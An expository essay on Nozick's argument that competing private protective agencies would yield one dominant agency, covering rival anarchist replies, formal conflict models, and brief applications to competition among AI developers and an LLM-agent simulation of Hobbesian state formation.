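# How one protective agency could come to dominate without a state, and whether AI could follow the same path

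## Protection without a state: the question and its terms

Governments today run police forces, courts and prisons, fund them through taxes, and stop anyone else from setting up rival ones. In principle, people could instead pay a company to guard them, judge their disputes and recover what others owed them, and switch companies if the service was poor. Would many sellers survive in such a market, as they do in food or insurance, or would one take over?

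The best-known argument that one seller would prevail comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that competition would leave a single protector in each territory, either one company or several joined in a common legal system. This protector would amount to a state, he argued, although nobody had tried to found one. He was answering anarchists, such as the economist Murray Rothbard, who think that every state inherently violates people's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, meeting Rothbard led Nozick to attempt a defence of a very small state.

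### Locke's state of nature

A *state of nature* is a condition in which people have no common government and each may enforce their own rights. Nozick takes his version from the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke's state of nature has a law but no officials. He thinks anyone can learn by reason that they ought not to harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. He argues that this law would be pointless if nobody could enforce it, so somebody must have the right to do so. Because people in the state of nature are equals, everyone must have that right if anyone does.

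Locke expected readers to find it strange that everyone has a natural right to punish offenders. In his example, a foreigner who commits a crime abroad never accepted that country's laws, yet its magistrates punish him anyway. Locke argues that if they have a right to do so, it can only be one that every person already had. He holds that anyone may punish an offender in proportion to the offence, but only the injured person may demand reparation.

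People are bad judges of their own quarrels. They favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish too harshly. In a later chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke lists three things that are missing without a government: a settled law that everyone knows, an impartial judge, and enough power to carry out a sentence against someone strong enough to resist it. He concludes that people will agree to set up a government, which can supply all three.

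Nozick thinks Locke turns to government too quickly. To judge how serious the defects of a state of nature are, one first has to work out how far people could repair them through voluntary arrangements, acting within their rights. He also presents one defect as worse than Locke did. A feud has no reliable end, because each side is safe only if it knows the other no longer feels owed anything, and one person's promise to stop can't assure it of that.

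### From mutual help to a paid service

Nozick starts with someone who lacks the power to make a stronger neighbour pay for damage. That person can ask others for help, and they may give it out of friendship or public spirit, or because they will want help themselves one day. The next step is a mutual-protection association, in which every member answers every other member's call for help.

Such a group soon runs into difficulties. Every member is always on call. Any member can summon the rest just by claiming to be a victim, and some members will be paranoid or quarrelsome, or will want to use the group to rob people. Two members may also accuse each other. The association could stay out of internal disputes, but Nozick argues that this policy would split it into factions and attract aggressors, who could join as many associations as possible to become immune from retaliation by any of them.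 He expects most surviving associations to have some procedure for finding out which party is right.

Through ordinary division of labour, some people then protect others for wages, and entrepreneurs sell protection policies of different scope at different prices. The result is a *protective agency*, a private body that defends its clients, judges their disputes and enforces its judgments. Nozick also calls this an "association". An *outlaw agency* is one that attacks other people or shields guilty clients instead of enforcing rights.

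Agencies would also have a reason to restrain their own clients. If a client takes revenge on someone without asking their agency, and that person's agency retaliates, the client's agency has to join a fight it had no say in starting. Nozick therefore expects an agency to refuse to protect clients from counter-retaliation unless the agency approved the original act, though he wonders whether some might instead charge much more for covering unapproved acts. Either way, firms would take over much of the enforcement from individuals before any firm had beaten another.

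Judging and enforcing are separate jobs, so a client could take a dispute to a neutral judge and use the agency only to enforce the ruling. Nozick grants this but says the jobs will tend to end up in one agency "for obvious reasons", which he does not give, so this step of his argument is weaker than it looks. Other writers on private protection keep the two jobs apart. The separation matters because an agency that must obey an outside judge has less room to impose its own view of a case.

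### What would make an agency a state

Nozick distinguishes a state from a protective agency by two criteria. The first is that a state claims the sole right to decide who may use force in its territory and when, along with the right to punish anyone who uses force without its permission. This idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, and Nozick finds it hard to define precisely. A country is still a state even if the Mafia uses force within it, and a lone person who announced a monopoly on force would not become a state. He therefore settles for a necessary condition, which is that a state must announce that it will, as far as cost and feasibility allow, punish everyone it finds to have used force without its permission.

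The second mark of a state is that everyone in its territory has its protection, or at least a claim to it, including people who pay nothing. Some people therefore pay for the protection of others.

An ordinary protective agency has neither mark of a state. A *dominant protective agency* is the agency, or joint system of agencies, whose decisions prevail over nearly everyone in a territory. Nozick thinks one would emerge because rival agencies would either fight until one won, divide the land between them, or agree on a common court. At first sight, a dominant agency also lacks both marks, because it protects only its paying clients and claims no special right to license force. A few *independents*, people who join no agency and enforce their own rights, may still live around it. In Nozick's example, some Native Americans might have lived this way if settlers had not driven them off their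 land and they had refused to join the society around them.

Nozick places an *ultraminimal state* between this agency and a state. It forbids others to use force without its approval, except in immediate self-defence, but protects only those who pay. A *minimal state* has the same monopoly on force but protects everyone, and does little else. Nozick describes it as an ultraminimal state plus tax-funded vouchers that people can spend only on a protection policy. To get from a dominant agency to a minimal state, his argument needs two more steps: a ban on private enforcement that puts the agency's clients at risk, and a duty to compensate the people whom the ban leaves worse off. The argument's moral justification depends mostly on these steps, and anarchists have attacked both.

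Nozick's talk of vouchers and taxes has left readers unsure what sort of organisation a minimal state is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes a state that may tax its citizens for police, courts and an army. The philosopher Eric Mack, writing for the fiftieth anniversary of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, says that the minimal state does not tax at all. On his reading, it sells protection to customers, has a chief executive, and is probably run for profit. Nozick's text gives this some support, because the agency's clients pay to protect the independents, as compensation for a ban that benefits the clients. If Mack is right, a company could become a minimal state and remain a company.

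### Patterns that nobody planned

Locke thought that civil society and money both needed a compact, and Nozick uses money to show how such a belief can be wrong. Under barter, a farmer with spare grain who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants grain. It is easier to swap the grain for something that more people want and then offer that to the shoemaker. Other traders reason the same way, and each person who accepts the popular good gives the next person more reason to accept it. Trade converges on a few goods that last and are easy to divide and carry. These goods become money without the traders ever meeting to adopt them.

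Nozick calls this an *invisible-hand explanation*, borrowing Adam Smith's phrase. Such an explanation shows how a pattern that looks designed can arise from a process in which nobody aimed at it. Another of his examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. Each household in the model is content to live among neighbours from the other group as long as its own group makes up at least, say, 55 percent of the neighbourhood, and it moves if the share is lower. Two groups cannot both have 55 percent of the same neighbourhood, so the smaller group starts to leave. Each departure lowers that group's share further, and the households that leave change the balance in the neighbourhoods they move to. The model can end in extreme segregation that none of the households wanted.

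In both examples people keep adjusting to what those near them have done, which Nozick calls an equilibrium process. He also describes filters, which remove whatever does not fit a pattern. In his account of protection, clients adjust by gradually moving to the stronger agency, and a filter removes associations that refuse to judge disputes between their own members, because these associations break up.

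A *hidden-hand explanation*, by contrast, attributes seemingly unconnected facts to somebody's design, as conspiracy theories do. Nozick's list includes the American failure to act on signs of the coming attack on Pearl Harbor, which conspiracy theorists thought was intentional but the historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained without a plot. Any monopoly can also be explained either way. If a protector became dominant because its managers bought off or crushed their rivals in order to rule, the invisible-hand account of its rise is false, however well it fits the final pattern.

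Nozick offers what he calls a potential explanation of the state, one that would be correct if everything in it were true and had operated. He does not claim that any actual state arose this way, but he thinks people learn a lot from seeing how one *could* have. The historical objection that real states began in conquest therefore does not refute him. But he also predicts that a dominant agency will emerge. If agencies competed for a long time under the conditions he sets out and none became dominant, something in the mechanism would have to be wrong.

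### One seller or many

Nozick represents the minimal-state libertarians, who think that a state limited to protecting rights is legitimate and that no larger one is. Anarcho-capitalists want private firms to replace the state altogether and expect competition among them to last. In *For a New Liberty* (1973), the anarcho-capitalist Murray Rothbard saw no reason to presume that protection is a natural monopoly, meaning an industry in which only one firm can survive in a given area. He argued that several police companies could coexist, as several large insurance companies do, but conceded that only a free market could show whether they would. The nineteenth-century economist Gustave de Molinari had expected several agencies in each city but only one in each rural area. Rothbard replied that modern technology would let urban firms open branches almost anywhere.

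In *The Machinery of Freedom*, first published in 1973, the economist David Friedman says that the number of agencies depends on what size of agency protects its clients most efficiently. He thinks existing police forces suggest a size well below a million clients, so his guess for the United States is "nearer 10,000 than 3". The number matters because he admits that two or three agencies could conspire to become a government, whereas if there were 10,000, customers could hire another to protect them. But the most efficient size for patrolling streets has little bearing on Nozick's case for dominance, which rests on strength. Unlike someone buying fire insurance, a client buying protection against other people cares how strong the protector is.

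As Mack notes, Rothbard and Nozick both expect agencies to arrange in advance how to settle disputes between their clients, and both would allow honest agencies to suppress outlaw ones. They disagree about whether a dominant agency may restrict competitors that are not outlaws. Rothbard says this violates the competitors' rights.

Some of the disagreement about the number of agencies may come from counting different things. Friedman has each pair of agencies choose an arbitrator by contract, and he expects many of them to use the same courts and nearly the same law. Nozick would count all the agencies under one system of courts as a single dominant agency, even if there were 10,000 of them. Friedman would still deny that they were a government, because he defines government as an agency of *legitimized* coercion. By this he means that most people accept as normal things it does that they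 would call crimes if a private person did them. His agencies would claim no right that their clients lack. So it helps to ask separately how many firms there are, whether one set of decisions prevails over all of them, and whether anyone can leave.

### The question applied to AI

The same question comes up about artificial intelligence in two forms. The first concerns competition among *frontier developers*, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. If a lead in capability helps a company to extend its lead, or to overrule the others, one company might end up making decisions that the rest have to accept. Most of what these companies sell has nothing to do with defending anyone, so they are not protective agencies, and the parallel depends on whether an advantage in AI works like an advantage in force.

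The other form concerns rivalry among the firms that provide AI-based protection, such as systems that find flaws in a client's software, watch a network for intruders or help to direct an army's weapons. This is closer to Nozick's market, because the value of the product depends on what attackers and other clients have. But these firms do only part of what his agencies do, since a company that guards a network does not normally put the intruder on trial or collect damages. The two forms can have different answers. One developer could supply the models behind hundreds of competing security firms, or several developers could survive while nearly everyone relied on one firm's defences.

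By extension, an independent in AI is a developer outside any common system of control. *Open-weight models* make it easier to remain independent. Anyone can download and run the weights of such a model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. A dominant developer or security provider that wanted Nozick's first mark, the final say over who may use this kind of power, would have to deal with people who already had some of it on their own machines.

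Unlike Nozick's agencies, AI companies already operate under governments, with courts that can hear their disputes and police who can enforce the judgments. By Locke's definition, they are therefore not in a state of nature towards other companies in the same country. Locke thought governments are in a state of nature towards each other, and that they can leave it only by joining a single political community, not by forming an alliance or signing a treaty. The comparison with Nozick's starting point is therefore fairly direct between countries. Inside a country, an AI company would have to become dominant under a state that already claims the final say over the use of force, or take that authority from the state.

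## How conflict between agencies leaves one in control

Nozick's case for a dominant protective agency starts in an area where several agencies sell protection and no government stands above them. Each agency judges quarrels among its own clients, since it would otherwise break up. Nozick adds that an agency can easily stop its clients from taking revenge on one another by leaving any client who does so to face the other's retaliation alone, so it does not need them to sign away the right to revenge.

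Agencies have to judge their clients' quarrels with outsiders too, if only to avoid paying for every fight a client picks. So when clients of two agencies have a dispute, each agency investigates and reaches its own verdict. If the verdicts match, the agencies have little to argue about, except perhaps which of them imposes the penalty. If the verdicts differ, one agency may try to punish someone the other believes is innocent and has promised to defend.

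### Three ways the clash can end

In one of three outcomes Nozick considers, the agencies fight and the same one always wins. The loser's clients find that their agency can't protect them from the winner's clients, so they move to the winner.

Alternatively, each agency's strength may fade with distance, so that each wins near its own base. Clients who live in the other agency's zone must then either move closer to their own agency or switch. Clients who once lived side by side end up in separate territories, and Nozick expects about as much conflict at the border as between states. This sorting could make later fights worse, because it removes a restraint on the weapons each side can use. In *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard argues that two police companies in the same city could not use bombs or germ warfare against each other without destroying themselves too.

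The agencies may also be evenly matched, each winning about half its fights, with clients who live among each other and have frequent disputes. After many battles, or a few skirmishes, or just by thinking ahead, their executives see that the fighting will not stop by itself. They agree to obey a third judge's rulings on cases where they differ, or they write rules about which agency handles which cases. Two firms remain, but Nozick describes them as parts of "one unified federal judicial system". In all three outcomes, nearly everyone in a given place ends up under a single set of decisions.

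### Why the second-best protector loses its clients

Nozick thinks protection differs from a product like a car because the worth of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. A cheap car runs just as well when the neighbours buy better ones, so makers of cheap cars can stay in business. Some other goods are also relative, such as a racing bicycle, which is worth less to someone who wants to win once the other riders have faster ones. But bicycle makers do not have to fight each other to deliver their product, whereas an agency that defends its client may have to stop another agency by force.

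An invented example shows how conflict between agencies could drive everyone to one of them. Agency A always beats agency B, everyone belongs to one or the other, and each person is equally likely to have a dispute with anyone else. A's policy works against everyone, because A wins against B's clients and judges disputes among its own. B's policy works only against B's other clients. As A grows from half the population to 80 percent, the share of people B's policy works against falls from 50 percent to 20 percent, although B may be just as good at its job as before. If full protection is worth $1,000 a year to a client, and partial protection is worth proportionally less, B has to charge $500 less than A at the start to be as good a buy, and $800 less by the end.

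Each client who leaves B makes B's policy worth less to those who stay, which gives them more reason to leave. Nozick calls this a "declining spiral" and says that the worth of the weaker product falls disproportionately as more people buy the stronger one. In the example, B's policy loses the same amount for each client who moves, but the loss grows relative to what remains. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 removes a fifth of the policy's worth, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, Rothbard complains that Nozick never explains why protection should have such economies of scale. The example supplies a reason unrelated to A's costs, but it depends on several assumptions.

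For conflict to leave one agency in control, the agencies must often reach different verdicts. In the example, they fight over every dispute between their clients. If they disagreed about only one such dispute in 20, B's policy would fail only in those cases, and it would still be worth 0.96 when A has 80 percent of the population. B could then keep its clients with a discount of $40. Nozick assumes that all the agencies are trying in good faith to apply the same law of nature, so they might well agree most of the time.

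For one agency to end up in control, the agencies must also fight when they disagree, and clients must be able to see who wins, which is hard if there are only a few fights. Switching agencies must also be easy. The stronger agency may not want a new client who is already in trouble with one of its existing clients. Other people have reasons to stay with a weak agency. For example, in *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996), Friedman imagines a religious sect whose members are forbidden to swear oaths, and which has its own agency to negotiate suitable court rules for them.

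With more than two agencies, strength may not decide which one dominates. In *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, the philosopher John Sanders imagines that A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, which he compares to the boxers Muhammad Ali, George Foreman and Joe Frazier. Suppose that A has 60 percent of the population, B has 10 percent and C has 30 percent. A's policy fails only against C's clients, so it works against 70 percent of the population. C's policy fails only against B's clients, so it works against 90 percent. Clients therefore have a reason to leave the largest agency, and the lead can keep rotating among the three.

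Nozick knew about such cycles, and in an endnote he leaves the reader to show that they too end in one agency or a federation. The agencies might well tire of fighting and negotiate, but Sanders asks why they should all accept one arrangement when A could make one deal with B and another with C. This weakens the prediction that a state would arise. Sanders admits that it does not hurt Nozick much, because Nozick can answer the anarchists' moral objection by showing that a state *could* arise without violating anyone's rights.

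Anarchists who foresaw that one agency would take control might refuse to hire protection. Nozick uses a simple game to explain why that would probably fail. Two people each decide whether to join an agency. If both join, each gets 5. If only one joins, that person gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither joins, each gets *x*. As long as *x* is below 10, joining is better whatever the other person does, because it brings 5 instead of 0 if the other joins and 10 instead of *x* if the other stays out.

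Now suppose that *x* is 7. Both people would prefer that nobody joined, yet both join and get 5. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. The state would here be the result of such a dilemma, although some theorists present it as the cure. An anarchist could not easily forbid others to join, because any group strong enough to enforce the ban would itself be a protective association.

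The case for joining depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for the person left outside. If the agency treated outsiders well enough to make staying out alone worth 6, joining would no longer always be better. Nozick also excludes some people from his prediction, such as pacifists who will not pay anyone to use force.

### Arbitration before any fight

Rothbard and Friedman dispute the assumption that agencies would fight. Battles are expensive and drive clients away, so Rothbard thinks every agency would agree with the others in advance on arbitrators and offer arbitration to clients as a vital part of its service. In *For a New Liberty*, he points out that American insurance companies were already settling more than 50,000 claims a year through voluntary arbitration.

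In Rothbard's example, Jones is robbed, and his court company, Prudential, finds Brown guilty. Brown's company, Metropolitan, finds him innocent. The companies then turn to an appeals judge whom both accept. The judge's ruling is final, because Rothbard's proposed legal code makes any decision reached by two courts binding.

Rothbard also accuses Nozick of contradicting himself. Nozick assumes that all the agencies act in good faith and do not aggress against anyone, but Rothbard says that at least one side in any battle must be an aggressor. This objection is less convincing, because two honest agencies can weigh the same evidence differently, and the one that gets it wrong will use force against an innocent person it believes is guilty.

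Friedman calls a small war between agencies the most obvious but least likely way to deal with a disagreement. He expects them to bargain over the law instead. In his example, quoted in Econlib (2008), some agencies want capital punishment and others oppose it. If the opponents feel more strongly, the agencies agree not to have it, and those that wanted it get something in return, such as not having to pay court costs.

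The invented example no longer works if agencies arbitrate, since clients then don't have to leave B just because it would lose a fight. Even if B is small, its policy protects a client against A's clients whenever the arbitrator finds for B's client.

But A always wins, so it may not want to arbitrate. A loses something in every battle, even when it wins, and it gains from arbitration only if it would lose less from unfavourable rulings than from fighting. It can also demand favourable terms. Friedman accepts that force lies behind the bargaining, since agencies that cannot agree on an arbitrator must settle their disputes by force or by improvised deals. There is also no higher authority to make the agencies keep an agreement. Nozick raises a similar problem about arbitration between individuals. Someone may promise to forfeit something valuable if they ignore the ruling, but then some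 agency has to enforce that promise. A's strength can therefore still influence the terms of the contract. If A gets better rules for its clients than B can get, B's policy is second-best again, though probably by much less than if A won every time.

Friedman answers that agencies would rarely reopen such bargains, just as countries do not move their borders by half a mile whenever one of them gets a little richer. Other agencies would also insist on keeping the existing rules as the basis for bargaining, because constant renegotiation is expensive and a breakdown could lead to violence. An agency would then succeed mainly by protecting its clients well rather than by being able to defeat its rivals. This is plausible if there are many agencies of similar strength, but much less so if there are only two, or if one is already stronger than all the rest together.

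### What counts as one agency

Rothbard's and Friedman's books came out after Nozick had drafted his account. He recommends both in an endnote but says neither leads him to revise it. Their main point fits his account, because one of his three outcomes already includes agencies agreeing on a court without a fight. He describes agencies affiliated in this way as "in essence, one".

Mack explains how Nozick's dominant agency could emerge without using force against anyone. People prefer an agency that belongs to a network with agreed ways of settling disputes. The more people a network covers, the more likely it is that a client's future opponent in a dispute will also belong to it, so growth attracts more clients and could make the network dominant.

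Rothbard denies that such a network is one system. He expects hundreds or thousands of arbitrators, and notes that the United States already had more than 23,000. He argues that a dispute needs only one further judge because it has only two parties, so no supreme court is needed above the others. The anarchist writer Roy Childs objected that, by Nozick's reasoning, all food producers together could be called a monopoly. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, repeats the comparison and calls Nozick's usage "an abuse of language". Warren grants that one agency could come to dominate, but thinks stalemates and stable markets are more likely.

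The comparison with food is not quite fair, because two agencies with opposite verdicts cannot both enforce them, while two farmers can feed their customers without agreeing about anything. But Nozick's description fits two agencies much better than it fits many. Two agencies that agree on a court share one court. Ten agencies form 45 pairs, and under Friedman's pairwise contracts each pair could in principle have a different court and different laws. In a passage that the Libertarian Institute quotes from *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman describes firms producing systems of law for profit, much as others produce books.

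Agencies would still have reasons to adopt common rules. With Friedman's guess of 10,000 agencies, there would be almost 50 million pairs. Many pairs would not need an agreement, because their clients would seldom meet, but negotiating the rest separately could be expensive. Friedman also notes that firms find it harder to write contracts when their customers live under different laws.

Some disputes also involve more than two people, despite what Rothbard says. Suppose a thief sells Ann's painting to Bea, who sells it to Carl, and Ann, Bea and Carl all have different agencies. One court may rule in a case between Ann and Bea that the painting became Bea's when she bought it, while another rules in a case between Ann and Carl that it still belongs to Ann. When Carl asks Bea for his money back, a third court has to choose which ruling to follow. The agencies need rules for this too, and Nozick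 cites the American Law Institute's work on conflicts between legal systems to show how complicated such rules can be.

In Rothbard's own system, all courts pledge to follow a basic legal code that forbids aggression, and he treats any agency that breaks it as an outlaw. If "one system" means only a common code and an agreed way to end disputes, Rothbard's anarchy already has one, and Nozick's conclusion would be right but much less surprising.

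A state needs more than a shared court. Later in Nozick's argument, the dominant agency has to decide that an independent's way of enforcing rights is too risky, and forbid it. A single company or a federation with a governing body can make that decision, but thousands of agencies with separate contracts have nobody who can make it for all of them. The rest of the argument works only if the "one" dominant agency is a body that can act against outsiders, and agencies do not create such a body just by sharing a court. They might create one later. Cowen warns in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* that a coercive monopoly may re-emerge among agencies that are able to cooperate.

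### Outlaw agencies and boycotts

Nozick also asks what would hold back an outlaw agency, which, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't try to respect people's rights. Other agencies could unite against it. People could also boycott its clients to reduce the chance that it would interfere in their own affairs. He doubts that a boycott would work, because people would have to find out who the clients were, and some clients would accept a partial boycott in return for protection in more situations.

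Rothbard is more hopeful. In *For a New Liberty*, he describes how medieval merchants enforced the rulings of their private courts by refusing to trade with anyone who ignored them. A merchant named John of Homing, who sold herring mixed with sticklebacks and rotten fish, paid for the loss under threat of a boycott. But Rothbard admits that ostracism would probably not be enough against muggers and bank robbers, so he wants courts to use force against convicted criminals. If a police company turned to extortion, he expects the honest companies to band together and suppress it.

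Other agencies can stop an outlaw agency only while they are stronger than it. In the invented example, A beats B every time. If A turned outlaw once it had 80 percent of the population, B could not stop it. The competition that made A dominant would have removed the main check on its conduct.

Both writers think an outlaw agency would lack the support that states get from people who obey them, pay their taxes and fight their wars out of a sense of duty. People whom an agency openly robbed would see themselves as its victims and give it no such help. But Nozick says this only of an agency that plunders without a plausible claim of justice. An agency could hold proper trials and usually punish the right people, yet favour its own clients in close cases. From outside, each biased verdict would look like an honest disagreement, and an agency that always won its fights would have little reason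 to give way.

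## When a small advantage in force grows into dominance: models and a simulation

Nozick's case for a single winner starts with an agency that wins every fight, but rivals are seldom so unequal. An agency 10 percent stronger than its competitor will still lose many fights, so we need to explain why a small lead would grow into control of a whole territory. According to Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, the economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1972 that people with an advantage in using force would overpower the weak and impose a government. That leaves open how large the advantage must be. The economist Jack Hirshleifer offered a way to work this out in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995).

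### How decisive fighting is

Hirshleifer imagines two sides that contest a fixed stock of resources, such as land. Each side uses part of what it holds for fighting and the rest for production, and no higher authority restrains either of them. Let F₁ and F₂ be the fighting effort of the two sides. Side 1 ends up with the share

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

of the land, and side 2 holds the remaining share, p₂. The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of conflict, meaning how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into an advantage in results. A side that makes twice its rival's effort holds 59 percent of the land if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1, and 80 percent if m is 2. Good walls probably lower m, because a weaker defender can hold out behind them.

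A small lead in effort still produces only a small lead in land. The lead can grow because land feeds soldiers. Suppose each side puts a fraction f of its resources into fighting, so that its effort is f times what it holds. Dividing p₁ by p₂ gives

p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m.

When the land stops changing hands, each side's resources are in proportion to its share, so F₁/F₂ equals (f₁/f₂) × (p₁/p₂). Putting this into the equation gives

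p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂)^m × (p₁/p₂)^m,

and collecting the shares on one side gives

p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1 − m)).

The new exponent is 1 when m is 0.5, 9 when m is 0.9, and 49 when m is 0.98. The table below shows the results when side 1 fights with a fraction 10 percent larger than side 2's. The middle column shows what the results would be if extra land didn't add to a side's strength and side 1 made 10 percent more effort.

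| Decisiveness (m) | Side 1's share if land adds nothing to force | Side 1's share if land adds to force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 70% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 99% |

If the sides start with half the land each and m is 0.9, side 1 has 52 percent after the first round. It can then field a larger force, which brings it to 54 percent in the second. Each gain is smaller than the one before, and its share stops growing at 70 percent. If m is 1 instead, the ratio of side 1's land to side 2's grows by 10 percent every round, and after 50 rounds side 1 has 99 percent and is still gaining.

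The figures in the last column assume that the weaker side keeps fighting with the same fraction of its resources even as it loses nearly everything. Suppose instead that each side picks the fraction that gives it the most income in the long run, and that side 1's only advantage is that side 2 pays 10 percent more for each unit of effort. Side 1 then ends up with 58 percent of the land at m = 0.9 and 79 percent at m = 0.98. The side with less land has more left to win, so it fights harder and makes up for part of its disadvantage.

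But fighting harder leaves less to live on. At m = 0.98, the weaker side in this example spends about 97 percent of its resources on fighting, and its income is about half a percent of what the whole territory could produce in peace. Even with equal costs, each side would put m/(2 − m) of its resources into fighting, which is a third at m = 0.5 and 96 percent at m = 0.98.

For Hirshleifer, anarchy therefore lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum each side needs to survive. High decisiveness can also push incomes below that minimum, so a weaker side may run out of food before it loses all its land. A breakdown of anarchy may produce a ruler, or it may produce what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", a disorder in which nobody holds anything securely. In the model in *冲突的技术与内生权威*, a Chinese paper on conflict technology and the origin of the state, the equilibrium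 is anarchy when decisiveness is below a critical level and a hierarchy with someone in authority when it is above.

Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objects that this describes only the kind of anarchy in which people settle disputes by violence. Like Rothbard and Friedman, Dowd thinks the cost of fighting gives both sides a reason to arbitrate instead. Hirshleifer had accepted in a footnote that both sides would gain from a peaceful settlement, but thought that under anarchy nobody could enforce one.

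The formula helps to show when this objection is strong. Between equal sides, peace frees a third of all resources at m = 0.5 and nearly all of them at m = 0.98, so a settlement is more valuable when decisiveness is high. But high decisiveness may also make a settlement harder for agencies to trust, because each side would be more tempted to secretly keep a slightly larger force and take almost all the land.

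### Lords who fight over peasants

*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) adds sellers of protection and their customers, who are absent from Hirshleifer's model. It starts with a population that has no guards or rulers.

Each peasant has one unit of time to divide between farming and guarding the harvest. A peasant who spends x on guarding keeps a share p(x) of the harvest, and bandits take the rest. In the simplest example p(x) = x, so the peasant keeps x(1 − x). The peasant does best by guarding half the time, which leaves him with 1/4. People turn to banditry as long as it earns more than farming, and the population settles at half peasants and half bandits. Since the peasants farm only half the time, output is a quarter of its potential.

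Villagers can protect themselves better by keeping watch or building a wall together. Konrad and Skaperdas assume that pooled effort goes further than the same effort spent alone. In their example, if everyone contributes z, each villager is as well protected as if they had spent the square root of z alone, so contributing 0.25 each protects them as well as spending 0.5 each alone.

A self-governing village has trouble collecting these contributions, because each of its k people gives up all the time they contribute but gets only 1/k of the protection it provides. In the example, each person contributes 1/(4k²) of their time. In a group of two, that is 1/16, and each person ends up with 0.35. In a group of ten, it is only 1/400, and each person ends up with 0.27. Both groups do better than under anarchy, where everyone gets 0.25, but the gain from pooling shrinks quickly as the group grows.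 Self-governing groups therefore stay as small as the technology of protection allows.

A lord can solve this problem by hiring full-time guards and charging tribute, but guards who can stop bandits can also rob peasants. The peasants keep only what they can withhold from the lord, and they can't rely on a promise of lower tribute because nobody could make the lord keep it. If the lord is no better than bandits at taking things, each peasant still gets 0.25. Output rises to almost 40 percent of potential if the lord needs few other troops, but the lord keeps the gain. If the lord is better than bandits at taking things, so that a peasant who spends x on guarding withholds only x², each peasant ends up with about 0.15. That is less than they had under anarchy, even though they are now perfectly safe from bandits.

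In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, anyone can become a lord, so profits attract rivals. Each lord then has to hire warriors as well as guards, to hold on to some peasants and capture others. The lords divide the peasants by the same kind of formula as Hirshleifer's, and in Konrad and Skaperdas's example a higher m means more warriors, fewer guards and fewer people farming. New lords keep arriving until a lord earns hardly more than a peasant. By then output has fallen almost back to its level under anarchy, because warriors and lords consume what bandits used to steal.

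Konrad and Skaperdas consider this the most likely stable outcome, which is a problem for anarchists. Rothbard and Friedman expect competing agencies to offer better service at lower prices because customers can leave, but the peasants in the model can't. Lords compete for them by fighting each other, so an extra competitor increases the resources spent on war without lowering the tribute. Konrad and Skaperdas defend the assumption that peasants can't leave by pointing to serfs and to peasants with nowhere better to go, who made up much of the population in many societies. The assumption fits a modern city less well, since people there could change their security company without moving house.

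The outcome also conflicts with Nozick's prediction of a single winner, but only partly, because each lord has a monopoly in one territory and Nozick counted a division of the land as one way for agencies to become dominant. The greater conflict is that these lords take as much as they can, while Nozick's agencies try to enforce their clients' rights.

No lord conquers the rest, although a small lead would allow this in Hirshleifer's model at high decisiveness. One reason is that the lords are equally capable. More importantly, they hire warriors at the going wage, and nothing limits how many a lord can afford. A lord who had lost most of the peasants could still hire as many warriors as the winner, whereas in Hirshleifer's model a side that loses land also loses the means to fight for it.

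Self-governing villages do worse than the lords' own peasants when they have to defend themselves against lords. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, villagers with two lords nearby each spend half their time on external defence, and the fraction rises with the number of lords. Konrad and Skaperdas found no case in which such villages survived, but they don't rule out survival under other assumptions.

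Two empirical studies suggest that people under such rulers face either more violence among the rulers or higher payments to them. Rogers, Smith and Wilson, in *Violence, Access, and Competition in the Market for Protection*, ran a laboratory market in which some participants were "elites" with the power to use violence and others were "peasants". Elites with greater access to the peasants fought each other much more, but took less tribute, than elites with limited access. In El Salvador, a 2016 pact between gangs reduced violence but raised extortion payments by about 20 percent, according to *Market Structure and Extortion*.

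### Nine agents and one ruler

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people would escape a "war of all against all" by submitting to an absolute ruler. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, tried to reproduce this process with language models. Their simulated world usually had nine inhabitants, or agents, each controlled by gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

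Every agent starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eats 1 unit of food a day. It remembers the last 30 events that involved it. Each day it chooses whether to farm, rob someone, propose a trade or give something away. The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. An agent that concedes becomes the robber's subordinate for good, and the robber is expected to protect it from others. If the robber later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates also become subordinate to that agent.

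In four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under one ruler, in one case by day 21. Dai and colleagues also varied the settings, and they report averages for 85 runs in all. Robberies fell from 39.1 percent of all actions before there was a single ruler to 3.7 percent afterwards. Farming rose from 47.7 to 73.7 percent of actions, and proposals to trade rose from 13.2 to 22.8 percent. The share of trade proposals that agents accepted changed little, from about a third before to 30 percent after.

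Some runs never produced a ruler. It isn't clear how many, though the analysis of convergence time covers 83 runs. Agents that could remember only one day took more than 90 days on average to converge, and sometimes never did. Convergence was also slow or absent when the researchers restricted the model to its most probable answers. At one such setting, the agents only robbed and resisted. Dai and colleagues had written the prompts so that the most probable answer would also be the most rational one, so by their own account the more rational agents were less willing to submit, which is awkward for a Hobbesian reading.

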